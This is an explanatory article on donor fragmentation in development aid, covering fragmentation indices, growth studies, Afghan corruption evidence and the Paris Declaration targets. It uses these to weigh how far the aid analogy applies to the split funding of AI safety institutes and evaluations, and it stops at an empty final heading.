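# Donor fragmentation and the international funding of AI safety and evaluation

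## What is donor fragmentation, and why ask about it for AI safety?

Donor fragmentation is the division of support for one country, sector or task among many donors, each with its own projects and rules. The term comes from development aid, the grants and cheap loans that richer countries and international organizations give to poorer countries. In the Paris Declaration on Aid Effectiveness (OECD, 2005), ministers from donor and recipient countries agreed that "excessive fragmentation of aid at global, country or sector level impairs aid effectiveness".

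AI safety, meaning research and testing that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, also has many separate funders, including governments, philanthropies, AI companies and international bodies. These funders choose their projects largely on their own. Researchers have hardly studied fragmentation among them directly, so the case for worrying about it rests mostly on an analogy with aid. The strength of that analogy depends on how fragmentation is defined in each field.

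### Many donors, no lead donor, many small projects

"Fragmentation" can mean at least three things. A recipient may have many donors. It may have no lead donor, meaning none with a large enough share to take responsibility for coordinating the others. Or it may have many small projects, whoever pays for them.

According to VoxEU's *Crushed aid*, the average developing country received aid from two donors in 1960 and from more than 28 in 2006. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a donor. The World Bank's *Aid Efficiency at a Glance Country Snapshots* (2024) counts agencies, so two ministries of the same donor government can appear separately. By that count, Ethiopia dealt with 209 agencies between 2017 and 2021.

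The number of donors in a country doesn't show how large their projects are. In the World Bank's sample of 19 countries, Bhutan had the fewest donor agencies, 79, and also the smallest average transaction, about $0.37 million. Bangladesh had more than twice as many agencies, but its average transaction was more than ten times as large. Bhutan has under a million people and receives far less aid in total, which probably accounts for much of the gap. Still, judging by donor counts alone, Bhutan would seem to have the simpler job. Worldwide, the average aid grant fell from $1.6 million in 2000 to $0.8 million in 2021, according to the World Bank's *Balancing act*.

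A lead donor matters because of its incentives. A donor that funds most of the work in a country bears most of the harm when projects interfere with each other. Knack and Rahman formally model a version of this in *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*. In their model, when a donor owns a large share of the other projects in a country, it hires fewer of the recipient government's administrators to run its own project. A donor with a 3% share has much less reason to limit its hiring.

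Writers disagree on the terms. The World Bank calls growth in the number of donors "proliferation" and keeps "fragmentation" for the splitting of money into more and smaller transactions. For Acharya, de Lima and Moore, donors proliferate when they spread their aid widely, and recipients suffer fragmentation as a result. Child, Wright and Xiao (2021), in *Aid Fragmentation and Corruption*, describe many donors with overlapping responsibilities in one area. This overlap deserves separate attention because donors who all do the same job pose a different problem from donors who each do a different one.

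### The fragmentation index

A common way to put a number on the division of support is an index that economists adapted from the study of market concentration. Write each donor's share of the total as a fraction, s₁ for the first donor, s₂ for the next, and so on up to sₙ. The fragmentation index F is one minus the sum of the squared shares:

F = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A single donor has a share of 1, so F is 0. With n equal donors, F is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows. F is the chance that two dollars, each drawn at random from the total, came from different donors.

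If five funders each provide 20% of the money, their squared shares sum to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, so F is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. If one funder provides 60% and ten others provide 4% each, the squared shares sum to 0.36 + 0.016 = 0.376, so F is about 0.62.

| Funders | Number of funders | Sum of squared shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with 20% each | 5 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| One with 60%, ten with 4% each | 11 | 0.376 | 0.62 |
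| One with 60%, twenty with 2% each | 21 | 0.368 | 0.63 |

The group of eleven has more funders than the group of five but a lower score, because squaring gives the large funder nearly all the weight. Whether that ranking is right depends on the worry. If the worry is that nobody is in a position to coordinate, the five equal funders are the harder case, and the index captures this well. If the worry is paperwork, the eleven are the harder case, since a recipient whose funders each want their own annual report would write eleven reports instead of five. In the last row of the table, twenty funders with 2% each replace the ten with 4%, which nearly doubles the number of reports but barely changes the index.

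The formula does not include the number of projects, so funding from a single donor scores 0 even if it is split into 500 tiny grants. The score also depends on which set of funding the analyst measures. Suppose five donors each give a fifth of a country's aid, and each is the sole funder of one sector (schools, clinics, roads, water or farming). The country scores 0.80, but each sector scores 0. Similarly, AI safety funding could be fragmented across the whole field yet depend on one funder for a particular kind of test, or it could be concentrated overall but fragmented for that kind of test.

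A lower score is not always better either, because an organization that relies on a few large donors has less to coordinate but can lose more of its funding when one of them leaves. The OECD's *Overview* (2026) reports that eleven donor governments have announced aid cuts, and that they supplied 63% of what members of the OECD's donors' committee gave to multilateral organizations in 2024.

### Four ways of dealing with many donors' money

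Harmonization means that donors use common procedures, work jointly or share standards, so that recipients do not have to deal with different requirements from each donor. Universities do something similar when they agree on one application form, so that a student applying to six of them fills it in only once. In the Paris Declaration, donors promised to use common arrangements for planning, funding and reporting, and to make fewer separate visits to the same country.

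A pooled fund combines money from several donors and spends it under one set of rules. In its definition, the World Bank emphasizes that each donor gives up exclusive control over its contribution.

A donor earmarks a contribution by restricting it to a purpose, place or project of its choice. For example, a former pupil might give her old school money only for the library roof. Donors like the control and visibility that earmarking gives them. The OECD's *The landscape of multilateral development co-operation* says that earmarking can help direct money to new priorities, but warns that it also fragments funding and raises transaction costs, the time and money people spend on negotiating, reporting and coordinating rather than on the work itself. If every donor to a pooled fund attaches its own restrictions, much of the benefit of having common rules is lost.

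Mutual recognition is an agreement under which each party accepts test results that the others produced. Similarly, some countries honour a foreign driving licence without requiring a second test. The OECD's *Examples of mutual recognition agreements hosted by international organisations* describes a more formal version for testing laboratories. National accreditation bodies first assess one another's competence. They then accredit laboratories and agree to accept results from all of those laboratories, so a manufacturer need not repeat a test in every country where it sells. ILAC, which was the international association of these bodies, used the slogan "accredited once, accepted everywhere" in its *Information for Regulators*. UKAS, the British accreditation body, reports that a successor organization now manages the arrangement. The parties don't have to share a budget, but they do have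 to trust each other's work, and the peer assessments are meant to give them grounds to do so.

### AI safety institutes, evaluations and the people who pay for them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, though its official name may differ. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute is part of the government's science and technology department and has more than 100 technical staff. They follow the development of AI, evaluate its risks to national security and public safety, work on safeguards, and report their findings to policymakers. They recently tested AI models on cyber tasks and found that two leading models whose weights anyone can download were about four to seven months behind the best closed models.

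Institutes have different purposes. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* argued in 2024 that the European Union's AI Office hardly belongs in the category, because it enforces a law while the others mostly do research and give advice. The Office nonetheless took on the role of the EU's institute. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists the EU as one of the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

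An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The documentation for *Inspect*, free software that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs, divides an evaluation into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a "scorer" that grades the answer. In a simple evaluation, the model explains how to set up website cookies securely, and the scorer compares its reply with a reference answer. In a harder one, the model works inside an isolated computer to find a hidden string of text, using the commands a human hacker would use, and the scorer checks whether it submitted the right string.

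Inspect is an evaluation framework, which is software that runs tests on a model and records the results. An evaluation suite is a set of test tasks with instructions for running and scoring them. Inspect comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and users can write their own. Two institutes that both use Inspect may therefore share very little if one tests for hacking skill and the other for knowledge of chemistry. Other institutes may run the same suite in different frameworks.

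Four kinds of funder pay for this work:

- governments, such as the British government, which funds the AI Security Institute;
- philanthropies, such as Coefficient Giving, an American grant-maker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until late 2025;
- AI companies, such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which employs safety researchers of its own;
- international bodies, such as the European Union, which runs the AI Office through the European Commission.

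The companies fit the analogy with aid least well because they fund safety work and also make the products that the evaluators test. Aid donors are seldom in that position.

### Three questions that evidence can answer

The worked example above shows how little we can learn by counting funders, though that is the natural way to check whether AI safety funding is "fragmented." If fragmentation does harm, the harm should show up in more specific places than the number of funders.

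Duplication is harmful when two funders pay for the same task and one would have been enough. Whether one is enough matters more in testing than in most aid, because two laboratories that measure the same thing independently can catch each other's mistakes, while two half-empty clinics on the same street are a waste. To judge whether two institutes duplicated work harmfully by testing the same model for the same danger, one therefore has to ask what people learned from the second test.

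**Are results incompatible?** Two evaluators may test the same model for the same ability and get scores that can't be compared, even if they use the same suite and framework. In Inspect's hidden-string example, the user decides how many attempts the model gets and how many messages it may exchange before the test stops. An evaluator who allows three attempts is measuring something somewhat different from one who allows a single attempt. For written answers, the user can also choose which AI model does the grading, and in the documentation's example the default grader is the model being tested. Common practice is still developing. In February, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, described the center's guidance on automated benchmark tests as a draft open for public comment.

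**Are recipients overburdened?** The concern in the aid literature is that dealing with many donors strains a recipient's administrative capacity, the ability of its staff and systems to plan, manage and account for what donors fund. The World Bank's *Beyond fragmentation* calls Ethiopia's dealings with more than 200 agencies "an administrative nightmare". In AI safety, the recipient is less obvious. It could be a small non-profit evaluator with grants from several philanthropies, or a ministry in a poorer country whose staff several donors want to train. An AI company faces a similar burden when several institutes ask to test the same model, though it is not an aid recipient. In each case, the useful evidence is the number of separate applications, reports and visits, and the share of staff time they take.

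A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A non-profit with a single funder can still be overwhelmed by that funder's paperwork, and two institutes that never run the same test can still give governments incompatible findings. The remedies also differ. An agreement on who tests what would reduce duplication, but it would not make scores comparable. For that, institutes need shared methods or, failing those, enough knowledge of each other's methods to make mutual recognition safe. A pooled fund with one reporting form would relieve an overstretched grantee, but it would not help a company that has five institutes asking for access to its next model.

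## Does having many donors make aid work less well?

On the evidence so far, splitting aid among many donors probably makes it less effective where the recipient government has few capable administrators, and perhaps also where money arrives faster than anyone can supervise it. The evidence of harm elsewhere is weak. Many people who work in aid believe that having separate donors does damage, and the first economists to test the idea across countries mostly agreed. Later researchers found harm in some settings but not others, and a few found that recipients benefit from having several donors. The question matters because joint reporting forms and pooled funds take effort to set up and require donors to give up some control, which is worthwhile only if having separate donors does real damage.

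### How separate donors could do harm

The most familiar complaint is about transaction costs. Officials negotiate an agreement with each donor, receive its visitors, keep accounts in its format and write progress reports for it. Much of this work takes about as long for a small grant as for a large one. If every grant took 40 days of officials' time a year, replacing one grant of $10 million with ten of $1 million would raise the total from 40 days to 400, nearly what two people work in a year.

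*Aid Proliferation and Economic Growth* (Kimura, Sawada and Mori, 2007) repeats a well-known statement by James Wolfensohn, a former president of the World Bank, that Tanzania files 2,400 reports to donors and hosts 1,000 donor missions each year, or about ten reports and four missions every working day. A footnote cites the economist David Roodman as saying that these numbers came from a misreading of an earlier study and that the reality was even worse. Such figures don't show what the reports and missions achieved. Some of the reports presumably helped catch mistakes or theft, and Tanzania would have had to write some of them even with a single donor.

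Donors also compete for staff. In a poor country, many of the people who could manage a donor's project well already work for the government. Suppose a donor can hire a skilled manager away from the health ministry. Her work would add 10 units of value to the donor's project, but her absence would reduce the total value of all the other projects in the country by 30, a net loss of 20. A donor that funds half of those other projects would bear 15 of the loss, more than the 10 it would gain, so it would not hire her, while a donor that funds a tenth of them would bear only 3 and would hire her.

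The hiring model in *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients* follows this logic. It also includes what Knack and Rahman call "altruism", a donor's concern for the success of other donors' projects. If the small donor in the example gave other donors' losses a third of the weight it gives its own, it would count a loss of 3 plus a third of 27, or 12, and it too would hold back. So a small share leads to poaching only when donors care mainly about their own projects. Kimura and colleagues mention a similar competition for matching funds, the money a recipient must put into a project alongside the donor's.

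A further worry is that nobody feels responsible for a result that many donors share. Kimura and colleagues formalize this with a model of teamwork that the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1982. N donors work towards one result, g, such as the growth that aid produces. Donor i makes an effort eᵢ, which costs it vᵢ(eᵢ), and receives sᵢ, its share of the result. For the group as a whole, each donor should keep adding effort until the last unit costs as much as it contributes:

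∂g/∂eᵢ = vᵢ′(eᵢ)

A self-interested donor instead weighs the cost against its own share:

(∂sᵢ/∂g) × (∂g/∂eᵢ) = vᵢ′(eᵢ)

The new term, ∂sᵢ/∂g, is the part of each extra unit of result that goes to donor i. These parts add up to 1 because the donors' shares add up to the whole result. A lone donor gets the whole extra unit and makes the right effort, but two or more donors can't each get all of it, so their combined effort is too low, and the shortfall grows with the number of donors.

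Suppose each unit of effort adds one unit to the result, an effort of e costs the donor e²/2, and donors split the result equally. Donors would do best collectively if each made an effort of 1. With four donors, each gets only a quarter of what it adds, so it stops at 0.25. Their efforts sum to 1, which is what a single donor would have contributed alone. This is far short of the 4 they could have achieved together, but the recipient is no worse off than it would be with one donor. The recipient loses only if dividing aid among donors also wastes something, such as officials' time.

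The argument also depends on what donors want. Kimura and colleagues point out that the shortfall disappears if every donor is fully altruistic and values the whole result. A donor that mainly wants the road built will put in more effort than one that mainly wants public credit for it.

*Donor fragmentation*, a later book chapter (Knack and Rahman, 2008), summarizes cross-country evidence that fragmentation may also distort how governments divide their spending and slow budget reform.

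### What a recipient can gain from several donors

If one donor pays for all of a country's teacher training and chooses a poor method, every school gets that method. With five donors using five methods, the ministry has a chance to find out which works best, provided that someone compares the results. The project page for *Competition or Chaos?*, a study by Ethan Sager and Jennifer Tobin, describes a "marketplace of ideas" in which donors compete, innovate and offer governments more choice. Child and colleagues suggest that having several foreign donors can also encourage good professional conduct if the volume of aid is moderate.

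Child and colleagues also list competition among the usual explanations of harm from having many donors, because donors competing for projects may settle for inferior ones. A minister who dislikes one donor's audits can look for another who asks fewer questions, and whether this freedom is good for the country depends a lot on the minister.

Researchers who worry about fragmentation usually regard a dominant donor as a helpful coordinator, but to the recipient it may look more like a monopolist. A VoxEU article argues that many countries have too few donors. In 2007, some sectors had more than 2,000 aid projects running at once, but the median sector had 19, so the crowded cases that dominate the debate are not typical. The article describes an index that identifies countries where one donor pays for a large share of the aid in many sectors and so has "a kind of monopoly power". The governments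 of those countries can't easily refuse the donor's terms. But the article acknowledges that the empirical studies, taken literally, support having a single dominant donor.

The remaining benefit of having many donors is protection if one leaves. Gutting and Steinwand (2017), in *Donor Fragmentation, Aid Shocks, and Violent Political Conflict*, studied 106 recipient countries from 1970 to 2008. They found that countries with more donors were less exposed to sharp drops in aid, and that such drops were less likely to set off violent political conflict there.

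Some evidence seems to point the other way. Betteridge and Howes (2014), in *Does fragmentation make aid unpredictable?*, describe a working paper on the gap between the aid donors plan and the aid they deliver. In it, Canavire-Bacarrezza, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp argue that aid is less predictable when relationships between donors and recipients are more fragmented, and they suspect that donors' wish to "fly the flag" around the world is part of the reason.

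Both findings can be true. Suppose one country has a single donor and another has five equal donors, and each donor has a 10% chance of pulling out in a given year, independently of the others.

| | One donor | Five equal donors |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of aid lost | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of losing some aid | 10% | 41% |
| Chance of losing more than half | 10% | 0.9% |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 0.001% |

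The country with five donors has to revise its budget far more often, which officials will experience as unpredictability, but it hardly ever faces a collapse in funding. Frequent small gaps may be the bigger nuisance for a finance ministry planning next year's salaries, while a rare large gap probably matters more for political stability.

The table makes having five donors look safer than it is, because it treats their decisions as independent. The same recession or change in political mood can lead several governments to cut aid at once, as eleven have recently announced they will. Having several donors gives the most protection when they are of different types, so that a philanthropy or a development bank is still paying when governments cut aid.

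The American withdrawal of 2025 showed how much can depend on a single donor. The United States was the government that gave the most aid directly to other countries. Its aid agency, USAID, funded or managed $34 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, about half of all American foreign assistance, according to Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava (2026). In *Aid shocks and political conflict*, Graham (2026) mapped the locations of aid projects within countries, registered the analysis in advance, and found that the disruption caused a substantial increase in conflict, including battles between armed groups and riots by civilians.

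This is strong evidence that suddenly losing a large donor does harm, but it doesn't prove that having more donors would have prevented it. Testing that would require comparing places that depended mostly on the United States with places that received just as much American money but also had other large donors. If the insurance argument is right, conflict should have risen less in the places with other donors.

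### The early cross-country studies

Economists first tested whether the harms outweigh the benefits by comparing countries. In *Donor Fragmentation and Bureaucratic Quality in Aid Recipients*, Knack and Rahman tested their hiring model with an index of bureaucratic quality for aid recipients from 1982 to 2001. Bureaucratic quality declined where aid came from many donors with small shares. It also declined where multilateral agencies, such as the World Bank, supplied less of the aid. Knack and Rahman treat the multilateral share as a rough measure of altruism, presumably because these agencies have less reason than a single government to favour their own projects.

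Both results fit the model, but they would also fit other explanations. The index rates how well the bureaucracy works, not how many administrators donors have hired. The pattern might look much the same if donors had hired no officials but had required too many reports from them. The multilateral share is also an imperfect proxy for altruism, since development banks run their own projects and need local managers for them.

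Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol (2009), in *Aid with multiple personalities*, looked directly at economic growth, using data on 112 developing countries from 1960 to 1999. They found that a country whose aid was divided among donors to the median degree would grow one percentage point a year faster than a country at the 75th percentile, where aid is more divided than in three quarters of the countries. They attribute part of the difference to corruption, which was higher where there were more donors.

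One percentage point is a very large effect. Over 40 years, it would leave the middle country about 49% richer than the other one, if they started level. Economists who study aid as a whole have struggled to find effects nearly as large. Kimura and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that aid has at best a small positive effect on growth, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It would be odd if the way donors divide aid mattered so much more than the aid itself. That is possible, since badly organized aid might do active damage, but the same result would also appear if donors tend to crowd into countries that are already in trouble.

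Kimura and colleagues tried to address that problem in a 2007 working paper. They used 440 observations from 67 countries between 1970 and 2001, along with OECD records of individual aid projects. They let the effect of aid on growth vary with donor concentration, to test whether an extra dollar raises growth more where fewer donors supply it. Their best estimates suggested that it does, and the advantage was greater where there was more aid, though with diminishing returns.

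However, as the concentration of donors rose, aid's effect on growth first increased and then fell, which implies that the best arrangement lies somewhere between a single donor and many. One would expect such a curve if both the drawbacks of fragmentation and the benefits of having several donors are real. In the version that Kimura, Mori and Sawada (2012) published five years later, the main conclusion is again that spreading aid among many donors harms growth, "especially in Africa".

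### Concentration, donor counts and weak administrations

Earlier studies had used different measures, periods and outcomes, which made it hard to explain disagreements between them. *Aid Fragmentation and Effectiveness* (Gehring et al., 2017) replicated the earlier approaches to three outcomes (growth, bureaucratic quality and education) and checked whether the results held under four measures of fragmentation, some based on how concentrated the money is and others on the number of donors.

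A regression of this type lets the benefit of aid depend on fragmentation. In its simplest form, with F for fragmentation:

Growth = a + b × Aid + c × F + d × (Aid × F) + other factors

The marginal effect of aid, meaning the extra growth associated with a little more aid, is then b + d × F. If d is negative, this effect falls as fragmentation rises. Gehring and colleagues found this pattern when they measured fragmentation by concentration.

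When they counted donors instead, they found no robust effect. An identity in the 2007 paper by Kimura and colleagues helps to show how the two kinds of measure can give different answers. The sum of squared donor shares, on which the fragmentation index rests, has two parts:

sum of squared shares = 1/N + N × σ²

N is the number of donors, and σ² is the variance of their shares, a measure of how unequal they are. In the earlier example of one funder with 60% and ten with 4% each, the sum of squared shares was 0.376. Of that, 0.091 comes from the number of donors and 0.285 from the inequality between the one large donor and the rest, which a count of donors doesn't measure.

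Growth therefore seems to depend on whether any donor has a large share, not on how many other donors there are. This fits poorly with the paperwork explanation. If reports and visits were the main burden, each additional donor would add to it, however small its share. The hiring and teamwork models fit better because in both, a donor behaves well when it has a large stake.

Gehring and colleagues also found that the harm to growth occurs only in recipients with low administrative capacity. Each mechanism could explain this. If donors hire five trained managers from a ministry, it loses 1% of them if it has 500 and a quarter if it has twenty. A capable government can also do the work of a lead donor by deciding who works where, refusing projects that don't fit, and insisting on its own reporting form. On that reading, aid needs someone in charge, and whether that is a donor or the recipient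 matters less.

There was, however, no systematic effect on bureaucratic quality, where Knack and Rahman had found harm. If donors lower growth by drawing staff away from the civil service, ratings of its quality should consistently fall too. The available ratings may be too crude to show this, because they give a whole national administration a single score and could easily miss the loss of a few key people in one ministry.

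Fragmentation had a positive effect on primary education. The reason is uncertain, but donors can work on schools separately, which they can't do with many other things they pay for, such as a national electricity grid or a tax system. Two donors can build schools in two districts without getting in each other's way, and a method that works in one district is easy to copy in the other.

Three members of the team, Dreher, Gehring and Michaelowa, later summarized the research for general readers in *Aid fragmentation and aid effectiveness*. They report only a few negative effects on growth, school enrolment and bureaucratic quality, except where recipients lack adequate administrative capacity. This claim is much narrower than earlier researchers' warnings of general harm.

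Testing three outcomes with four measures gives twelve chances to find an apparent effect. If fragmentation had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be about 46%. The tests are not independent, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason to trust patterns that appear across several measures more than any single result. Dividing countries into those with strong and weak administrations adds further chances, although here the researchers had a reason to expect a difference before they looked.

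Sager and Tobin (2025), in *Competition or Chaos?*, have begun to test within countries whether capacity decides if fragmentation helps or hurts. They study 13 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and use surveys of citizens to judge how well local governments work. They measure economic growth by the change in night-time light seen from satellites, since richer places tend to be brighter at night. If capacity is decisive, the estimated effect of fragmentation on growth should be positive where local governments are capable and negative where they are weak. The early results below are for larger units such as provinces and for the smaller districts within them.

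| Local governments | Estimated effect of fragmentation | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provinces, high capacity | 3.19 | 3.35 | 580 |
| Provinces, low capacity | −6.50 | 3.84 | 1,741 |
| Districts, high capacity | 0.02 | 2.10 | 1,613 |
| Districts, low capacity | 0.19 | 1.90 | 4,840 |

The standard error measures the uncertainty in each estimate. By convention, researchers treat an effect as distinguishable from zero only if it is at least about twice its standard error, and none of these effects is that large. The provinces show the expected signs, with a gain where government is capable and a loss where it is weak, but the districts show neither. For now, this new test neither confirms the role of government capacity nor gives much reason to reject it.

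### Corruption in Afghan districts

Comparisons between countries are weak because countries differ in many ways besides their donors. Child and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing districts within Afghanistan, which all had the same national government and laws. Some districts had a single donor and others had several.

Afghanistan was also an extreme case, receiving $120 billion in aid from the United States alone between 2000 and 2012. According to a press release from SKKU, the South Korean university where Child works, the researchers combined records of more than 30,000 aid projects in 330 districts with a large household survey. NATO, which was then fighting in the country, had collected the survey data, which covered corruption and officials' misuse of power.

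Corruption fell significantly where a single donor delivered the aid. When several donors worked in the same district, the benefit shrank or disappeared, and under some conditions aid made corruption worse. The explanation resembles the teamwork model. When a dozen agencies pay for work in one district, each can assume that another is watching the contractor, and nobody knows everything he has already received.

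Two details help to show when this happens. The first is the type of project, as the problem arose overwhelmingly in construction and the delivery of supplies, and much less in services such as education. Child and colleagues present this as evidence for a mechanism that links infrastructure and physical goods to "waste and leakage". For example, a contractor can put less cement in a bridge and sell the rest, and can perhaps bill two donors for the same bridge. Teaching involves less that can be resold. The contrast also fits the positive result for primary education in the cross-country work, although building a school is a construction project too.

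The result also depended on the amount of aid. Having several donors went with better institutions at moderate levels of aid, while the harm appeared at high levels. This matches the earlier finding by Kimura and colleagues that donor concentration helps more when there is more aid. It may also be another form of the capacity result, since a district office that can keep track of five projects may lose track of fifty.

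The number of donors was informative here, though it had shown no robust effect on growth across countries. Scale may explain the difference. A national count includes many donors who don't get in each other's way, since two donors in the same country might work 500 kilometres apart and never deal with the same official. Donors in the same Afghan district are more likely to interfere with each other because they probably share contractors, roads and a governor.

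The published claims have narrowed somewhat over time. A 2021 summary by Child and colleagues also reported that aid from a single donor improved public opinion and reduced conflict, and that fragmentation significantly weakened these benefits. The abstract of the final article, published in *The Review of Economics and Statistics* in May 2026, covers only corruption. The corruption finding is now the best-supported part of the work, but it is unclear how far it applies outside a war, with more ordinary sums of money.

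### Why it is hard to show cause and effect

Donors do not choose countries at random. A war or famine can bring in dozens of agencies within months, and the country's economy will probably do badly whether or not they coordinate. An analyst who sees many donors and slow growth may then blame the donors for damage the disaster caused. Conversely, if donors crowd into well-run countries because projects succeed there, those countries' good performance will hide any harm the crowding does.

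Djankov and colleagues found more corruption where there were more donors. Here too, the causation may run the other way, because donors who distrust a corrupt government may avoid its budget and set up many separate projects of their own.

Regional differences can also make fragmentation look more harmful than it is. In the data that Kimura and colleagues used, Japan was the dominant donor in East Asia throughout, while donors in sub-Saharan Africa mostly had similar shares. East Asia also grew much faster, for reasons that have little to do with the number of aid agencies, so a naive comparison would credit some of that growth to Japan's large share. Kimura and colleagues allow for regional differences, and their later finding that the harm from fragmentation is especially clear in Africa suggests that they were not simply comparing the two regions.

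To deal with reverse causation, the study used a statistical method called system GMM. Part of the method looks at changes within each country, which removes the influence of permanent features such as geography. The method then uses past levels of aid and concentration to predict present levels, and relates only the predicted part to growth. A famine this year cannot have changed the number of donors several years ago, so it should not distort the estimate.

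However, the method assumes that past fragmentation has no lasting effect of its own. If donors weakened a country's civil service in the 1980s and the country grew slowly in the 1990s as a result, that assumption would be false and the method would give the wrong answer. Knack and Rahman were worried about this kind of slow damage. Kimura and colleagues also assume that aid does not affect the quality of a country's institutions, which they acknowledge as a caveat. If fragmentation does its harm by weakening institutions, an analysis that holds institutions constant will probably miss part of it.

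The OECD's project records cover its member governments, development banks and UN agencies. As Kimura and colleagues point out, they leave out China, oil-exporting donors and many charities. A country could therefore appear to have a clear lead donor when another donor of equal size is missing from the data.

Comparing districts within Afghanistan avoids the differences between national governments, but agencies still chose which districts to work in. In a war, those choices would have depended partly on the fighting, the army's priorities and the local governor's connections, any of which could affect corruption directly.

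Because of these problems, we cannot confidently estimate how much growth a country loses for each additional donor, and Djankov and colleagues' full percentage point should not be used as such an estimate. It is still reasonable to say that the number of donors alone is a poor guide to how well a country's aid works. Harm is most plausible where the recipient's administration is weak and no donor has a large enough stake to take charge, and the Afghan evidence suggests that large construction budgets also raise the risk. A country with a capable ministry may even do better with several donors than with one, particularly in a field like primary education, where donors can work side by side.

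## Why did the main agreement to harmonize aid miss its targets?

The Paris Declaration of 2005 asked donors to give up some control over their aid, but donors that kept their control faced almost no consequences. This is the most plausible reason why donors and recipients met only one of their 13 targets for 2010. Recipient governments also fell short, and some targets were badly designed, but progress was weakest on changes that depended mainly on donors.

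### What the Declaration asked for

More than 100 donors and developing countries agreed to the Declaration in 2005, and more than 170 governments and other authorities had endorsed it by 2011. It has five principles. Ownership means that recipient governments set their development priorities. Alignment means that donors support those priorities and use the recipient's own systems for budgeting, purchasing and auditing. The others are harmonization, managing for results (both sides pay attention to what the aid achieves) and mutual accountability (each side answers to the other for its promises).

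The signatories spelled these principles out in 56 commitments and chose 12 indicators to track them. Some indicators had two parts, and 13 of the resulting measures had a target for 2010. Brookings' *It's Complicated*, a commentary published the day the final results came out, counts these targets among the Declaration's successes. Debates about the quality of aid had been vague before, and without targets nobody would have known how far donors had fallen short.

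The OECD surveyed 34 countries in 2006, 55 in 2008 and 78 in 2011. Recipient governments coordinated the survey in their own countries, and donors supplied much of the information. According to the OECD's *Aid Effectiveness 2005–10* (2011), the last survey covered more than $70 billion of aid, around three quarters of the core aid that developing countries received. Countries volunteered to take part, so the group changed from one survey to the next. The fairest comparison uses the 32 countries that took part in both the first survey and the last.

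### One target out of thirteen

Several targets concerned work that donors could do together. A joint mission is a visit from abroad that donors make together, or that one makes on behalf of others. Joint analysis covers studies of a country that donors do with each other or with its government. Aid counts as using common arrangements when it supports a programme that the recipient runs under a single budget. A parallel project unit is an office that donors set up outside the government's normal departments to run their own project.

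| Measure | 2005, 32 countries | 2010, same 32 countries | 2010, all 78 countries | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint missions | 20% | 22% | 19% | 40% |
| Joint analysis | 41% | 44% | 43% | 66% |
| Aid using common arrangements | 42% | 48% | 45% | 66% |
| Parallel project units | 1,696 | 1,158 | not comparable | 565 |
| Coordinated technical cooperation | 49% | 51% | 57% | 50% |

In the 32 countries, donors needed to raise the share of joint missions by 20 percentage points but raised it by only two. The share of joint analysis rose by three points, against a target of 25. Donors did better on parallel units, whose number fell by 538, nearly half the promised reduction.

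Recipients missed their targets too. Only 37% of the countries surveyed had a sound national development strategy, against a target of 75%, and 38% had a system for reviewing donors' and governments' promises together, against a target of 100%. But recipients had started from a low level and improved a great deal. The OECD found significant progress on several measures that were mainly the responsibility of recipient governments, and little on several that depended largely on donors.

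These results show that donors broke promises, but not that aid worked less well. The indicators track procedures that the signatories believed would improve aid, and the growth studies show how hard it is to demonstrate harm from having many separate donors. *What Happens When Donors Fail to Meet Their Commitments?*, a post by Perakis and a colleague at the Center for Global Development (2011), cites Tanzania as an example. Its government had some success in getting donors to follow the Paris principles, yet nobody seemed to think that aid achieved more there than elsewhere.

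Separate procedures can still be very wasteful. Perakis describes an aid project in Vietnam where buying five vehicles took 18 months and 150 government workers because the aid agencies had different purchasing rules.

### The target they met

Technical cooperation is aid in the form of expertise, such as advisers and training. To count as coordinated under the target, it had to match priorities that the recipient's authorities had communicated, the authorities had to control it, and donors had to use any existing arrangements for coordinating with each other. Perakis sums up the target as a promise by donors to talk to each other more, which is a little unfair because it leaves out the first two conditions.

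However, these conditions are loose. A government plan that lists dozens of priorities will match almost any training course. Officials can disagree about whether a ministry controls an adviser whom a donor chose and pays. The last condition requires nothing of donors where nobody has set up a way to coordinate.

The target was also only one percentage point above the starting point, since 49% of technical cooperation in the 32 countries already counted as coordinated in 2005. Donors had passed the target by 2007, but then lost some of that gain. The higher figure of 57% for all 78 countries does not measure improvement, because it includes 46 countries that were not in the original comparison.

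The support often remained what the OECD calls "supply-driven", meaning that donors provided what they had to offer, which was not always what recipients needed. Many donors had no comprehensive policy for building capacity, and they tended to set goals for things they delivered themselves, such as the number of officials trained, which is much easier to measure than whether a ministry runs better.

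In a related survey of 13 fragile states, meaning countries with weak institutions or recent conflict, one of the most common complaints was that donor agencies hired away public servants. Some donors were therefore paying to strengthen governments while they or other donors recruited those governments' staff.

The share of joint missions hardly changed, even though sharing a visit takes little more than talking and Perakis mentions coordinated missions as an example of a simple and uncontroversial reform. This suggests that donors will not meet a target just because it only requires talking. A joint mission has a date and a list of participants, and usually at least one donor has to change its plans. But whether technical cooperation is coordinated is a matter of judgement, so a donor can raise its score by describing the same project differently.

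A useful test of a target is therefore whether a donor could meet it without changing any of its projects. Donors could probably have met the target for coordinated technical cooperation that way. The OECD acknowledges that countries may have interpreted some definitions differently from one survey to the next, and warns that pursuing the indicators could draw attention away from real needs. Perakis was also struck that Japan scored so well despite its reputation among people working in recipient countries.

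### Improvements that the targets missed

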